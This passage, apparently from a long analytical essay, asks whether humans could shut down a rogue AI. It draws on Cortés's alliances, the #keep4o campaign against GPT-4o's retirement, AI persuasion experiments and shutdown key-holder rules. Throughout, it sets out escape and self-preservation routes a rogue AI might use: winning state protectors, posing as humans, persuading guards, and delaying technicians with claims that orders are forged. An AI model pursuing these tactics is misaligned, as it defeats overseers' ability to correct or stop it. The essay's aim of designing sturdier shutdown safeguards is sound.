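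Kokotajlo answers that software could be enough, such as programs that fly drones, aim missile defenses, break into enemy computers or sort intelligence. The ally would already own the drones and missiles, and the AI would make them work better. In Patel's interview, Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar case from the American invasions of Iraq, where better-aimed weapons contributed to extremely lopsided losses. An ally with that kind of advantage would need fewer soldiers. Software is a plausible substitute for Spanish crossbows, but only if the ally already has a modern army and the software is clearly better than the human-controlled AI used by the other side.

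People today would also know more than the Aztecs did. They have read about Cortés, and they could learn that the ally offering help was a machine. One of Lee's readers predicted that the first sign of an AI scheming in politics would unite people against it, whatever their other quarrels. That may be right about the public, but the Tlaxcalans knew the Spaniards were foreign and dangerous and still allied with them. They misjudged what the Spaniards would do after the victory, and people could make the same mistake about an AI even if they knew it was a machine.

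An AI could also negotiate in many places at once, which Cortés could not. When he left Tenochtitlan to fight Narváez, his deputy massacred thousands of unarmed people at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Copies of one AI could deal with 50 governments at once without leaving any of them to a reckless deputy. But those governments could quickly compare what they had been promised. If two of them found that the AI had promised both the same disputed province, it would lose both as allies.

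Kokotajlo's argument is least developed at the end. He imagines a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers. Spain had settlers and soldiers to send, and the company had its officers, but he doesn't say what an AI would have in their place. The ending matters less than the beginning, however, for the objection that armed humans can always pull the plug, because an AI with armed protectors is already hard to switch off.

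### A government with something to gain

Today's equivalent of Tlaxcala would be a state that protected an AI because the state was losing to a rival. Shulman describes an AI that has escaped from a leading country and approaches governments that have fallen behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China. It offers them technology in exchange for servers, workers and protection. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, so the government would not have to rely entirely on trust. Such a state would give the AI the "headquarters" that Holden Karnofsky described, guarded by a national army.

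Patel hoped that no government would be so stupid. Shulman replied that each would worry about the others, "If you don't do it others may accept the deal." Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values the AI's help at 10, would lose 100 if the AI betrayed it, and thinks betrayal is 20% likely. Accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it should refuse if everyone else will. But suppose it would lose 40 if a rival accepted instead, and the chance of that is r. Refusing is worth −40r, so accepting is better when r is above 30%. Two rivals could each take a bargain that neither wanted because they didn't trust each other to turn it down. Inspections or a direct line between the two capitals would help by lowering r.

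An AI needs only one country to agree to host it. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 86%. But most of them could not protect the AI for long. A small country without many AI chips would be a poor host, and stronger states could invade it or cut its cables. Nuclear weapons would make other states hesitate to attack, but only nine countries have them. If each of those nine had the same 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is under 9%.

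The protector might not believe it is helping a rogue AI. Patel suggested that an AI could pose as a human group, such as Japanese gangsters who needed servers. A government might also knowingly run a foreign AI but disbelieve its rival's warning that the AI was out of control, since the rival would want the AI shut down either way. The protector also doesn't have to be a whole state. One side in a civil war or a general planning a coup would already command soldiers, and might value the AI's advice more than anyone's safety rules.

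This would defeat two of the six conditions. Nobody outside the country would have the authority to order a shutdown there, and anyone who tried to force one would face other armed people. The host could still pull the plug, as long as it controlled the building and the power supply. Tlaxcala was in a similar position in September 1519 and again in July 1520. It could have destroyed the exhausted Spaniards, but both times it also faced a stronger enemy.

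## People who defend an AI

A government that shelters an AI expects something in return, but people might protect one just because they are fond of it. Critics of the objection often say that an AI could talk people into defending it. Nobody has reported a rogue AI doing this. The closest case is GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI withdrew in August 2025, brought back after users protested, and removed from ChatGPT six months later.

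### Withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by the count in Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Part of its appeal came from its training. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the answers users preferred, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update because it flattered people too much.

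On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without notice. Users protested within hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to restore the model for subscribers (Willison, 2025). By August 12 every paying customer had it back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. In October, questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream with Altman. He said the model was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep it for now.

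On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. The company said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It said that its newer models now had better personalities, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

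OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that another reason for retiring GPT-4o was the difficulty of containing its potential for harm, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

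The campaigners estimated that ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so the 0.1% would be 800,000 people a day. They also objected that most users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying, for example, 2% of those paying users would be using GPT-4o each day.

### Petitions, letters and a cancellation strike

The users organized under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts with that tag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each on average. One petition had 21,900 signatures shortly after the retirement (GovTech, *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, 2026), which is less than 3% of 800,000.

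Supporters of GPT-4o mailed handwritten letters to OpenAI and posted videos of themselves crying. They gathered more than 1,000 testimonials and surveyed 604 people about what the model did for them. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) appealed to regulators and investors and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13. It demanded continued access, a public apology and the release of the model's weights.

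The movement argued that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4o as a companion and then treated people's attachment to it as an illness. It described the model as an aid for neurodivergent and disabled users, and accused Altman of breaking his promises. Some supporters had more serious reasons. A marketer in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Someone who believes a model keeps people alive has a much stronger motive to defend it than an ordinary customer whose product is discontinued.

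About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% the way it wrote, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could fall into two categories. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, and has so far checked only part of the results against a human reader's classifications.

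In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work. Posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely to use the language of rights. Lai reports this only as an association, in posts from 381 accounts, though the press release calls it proof that the revolt was mathematically predictable.

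### What the protest delayed

Because users were attached to GPT-4o, OpenAI kept it available for about six months after first deciding to retire it. Nobody used force, and there is no sign that the model planned or organized the users' campaign. Campaigners complained that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If they were right, people defended the model even though its responses favored replacing it.

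However, OpenAI did switch the model off in August, and the protest got the company to switch it back on. Attachment would therefore threaten a last-resort shutdown less in the first hour than in the following weeks, when a government has to keep machines disconnected while people ask for them back.

The protest also failed when OpenAI was determined to retire the model. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, but the company went ahead anyway. It had replacements ready by then and good reasons to want the model gone. Officials would have far stronger reasons to shut down an AI they believed was rogue, but they would first have to be convinced that it was.

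None of the campaigners had access to the servers, and an AI's admirers can do much less to help it without that access. Some OpenAI staff disliked the model. One, who posts as Roon, called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning that it did not reliably behave as it should, and added, "I hope it dies soon."

The campaign's demand for GPT-4o's weights matters more to the objection than its petitions do. If OpenAI published the weights, no company could retire the model. Only 976 posts in Wu's collection, 3.5% of those that made a demand, asked for long-term preservation or independent use. But 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a new proposal in October 2026 that asked only for the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) describes other users who had already begun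 to build imitations.

OpenAI has not agreed to publish GPT-4o's weights. It kept the model available to software developers after February and plans to end that access on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A rogue AI with equally devoted users could encourage them to demand the publication of its weights, and outsiders would think the dispute was about consumer rights. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who thinks that users opposing a model's retirement out of attachment is itself a safety problem.

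### Nine minutes with a persuasive machine

GPT-4o's users had talked to it for months, while experiments on AI persuasion usually measure only how far one short conversation changes an opinion.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults each chat with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. They ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, further than two models thought to be considerably larger did. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

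Facts, or statements that sounded like facts, worked best. Models told to present plenty of evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Using ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

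It was less clear in 2025 whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some earlier comparisons favored AI and others favored people, largely because their settings differed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, and linked this advantage to the AI's more emphatic language.

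In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger opponents. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary volunteers could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did.

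| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Emphatic language did not explain the AI's lead this time.

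The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any amount of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

Most of the influence faded. The researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When the researchers gave people in the donation experiment another chance to give, they found no remaining effect from the AI or the human persuaders.

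### From an opinion to a locked gate

A soldier who defends a data center against other soldiers risks prison or death, while someone who changes their opinion about a tax risks nothing. The soldier's comrades will also be arguing against defending it. The persuasion experiments paid participants to read what the AI wrote, but soldiers who leave their phones behind won't read any of it.

Even so, an AI might need only a few exceptional people to defend it, so their reactions matter more than the average person's. Suppose researchers could score people's willingness to protect an AI against orders. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, and people act only if they score above 70. About one in 32,000 people would act. If a conversation with the AI raised everyone's score by 13 points, about one in 1,160 would. Among the 36,000 people needed to guard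 300 sites in the earlier example, the number of defenders would rise from about one to about 31.

These numbers are invented, and a 13-point shift in a political opinion may not carry over to something as dangerous as defending an AI. Approaching people could also expose the AI. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it, and it had to approach 1,160 people to find one defender, it would almost certainly be reported first.

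The AI's odds improve if it can identify people who are already fond of it. Among people with an average score of 40, the same conversation would persuade about one in eight, and the AI would have a 92% chance of making eight approaches without being reported. A chatbot that had talked to an engineer every night for a year could predict fairly well how that engineer would react, but none of the experiments tested relationships that long. Attachment also seems to work differently from debate. GPT-4o's defenders wrote mostly about trust and warmth, while the AI in the experiments persuaded people by making a large number of claims.

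An AI may be able to delay a shutdown without anyone rebelling. It could tell a technician that the shutdown order looked forged, or that patients would die if the power went off. A conscientious technician might then stop to check, even if they didn't like the AI, and even a short delay would help the AI.

### Voters against data centers

Most of the public would probably not defend a data center. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

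Voters were thinking about local issues, not a rogue AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Someone can vote against a nearby data center and still talk to a favorite chatbot that runs in another state. The 41 places also may not represent the whole country, because the issue was contentious enough there to reach the ballot.

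The votes still support the objection's third condition, that somebody with authority decides. A mayor or governor who closed an unpopular building would have less to fear from voters, though that could change if the closure stopped their bank cards from working. Public hostility does much less to ensure that the people at the site obey, because even if 99% of a country favored a shutdown, someone in the other 1% could hold the key to the generator room.

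### One supporter in the right place

Armies and banks have long had to guard against a single disloyal employee. They often use a two-person rule, which requires two people to act together. American nuclear missile crews follow this rule so that no officer can launch alone.

Requiring two people to agree before cutting the power could make a shutdown less reliable, because an AI would need to win over only one of them to block it. Letting either person cut the power alone is safer. Suppose a government wants to close 300 sites, each with two keyholders, and each keyholder has an independent 1% chance of siding with the AI. If both must agree, about six sites would be expected to stay on. If either can act alone, there is only about a 3% chance that any site stays on.

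| Rule at each site | Who can block the shutdown | Chance that it fails at a given site | Chance that it fails at one or more of 300 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | That person | 1% | 95% |
| Two people must act together | Either of them | 2% | More than 99% |
| Either of two people can act alone | Only both together | 0.01% | 3% |

The last row assumes the two people decide independently. But colleagues talk to each other, and the same AI may have talked to both. If one person's support for the AI raised the other's chance of supporting it to 20%, the shutdown would fail at at least one site 45% of the time. It would help to choose people from different employers, such as a technician from the data center and an engineer from the power company, and to keep them from relying on the same AI for advice.

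Letting one person act alone also makes false alarms and sabotage easier. An operator could limit the damage by letting anyone on duty unplug the network cables, which take only minutes to plug back in, but requiring two people to destroy hardware. Reconnecting a site should also take two people, because otherwise one supporter of the AI could undo the shutdown during a night shift.

Replacing a guard or technician who refuses is too slow for the first minutes of a shutdown, unless the replacement is already in the building. Rotating staff regularly would give an AI less time to build a relationship with any one of them, but more people would hold a key over time. If 12 people took turns over a year, each with a 1% chance of siding with the AI, the chance that at least one did would be 11%.

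In the 2026 experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages. This suggests that the people responsible for a shutdown could also protect themselves by getting information about the model from colleagues instead of talking to it. They would still be exposed outside work if they used a chatbot at home.

Officials are harder to replace than guards, and one official who hesitates can hold up all 300 sites. Even an official with no fondness for the AI could cause this delay by requesting one more legal opinion, and the AI could supply the arguments for requesting it. A government could name deputies in advance and let them act if their superior had not decided within ten minutes. This would work only if at least one deputy had not spent that time consulting the same AI.
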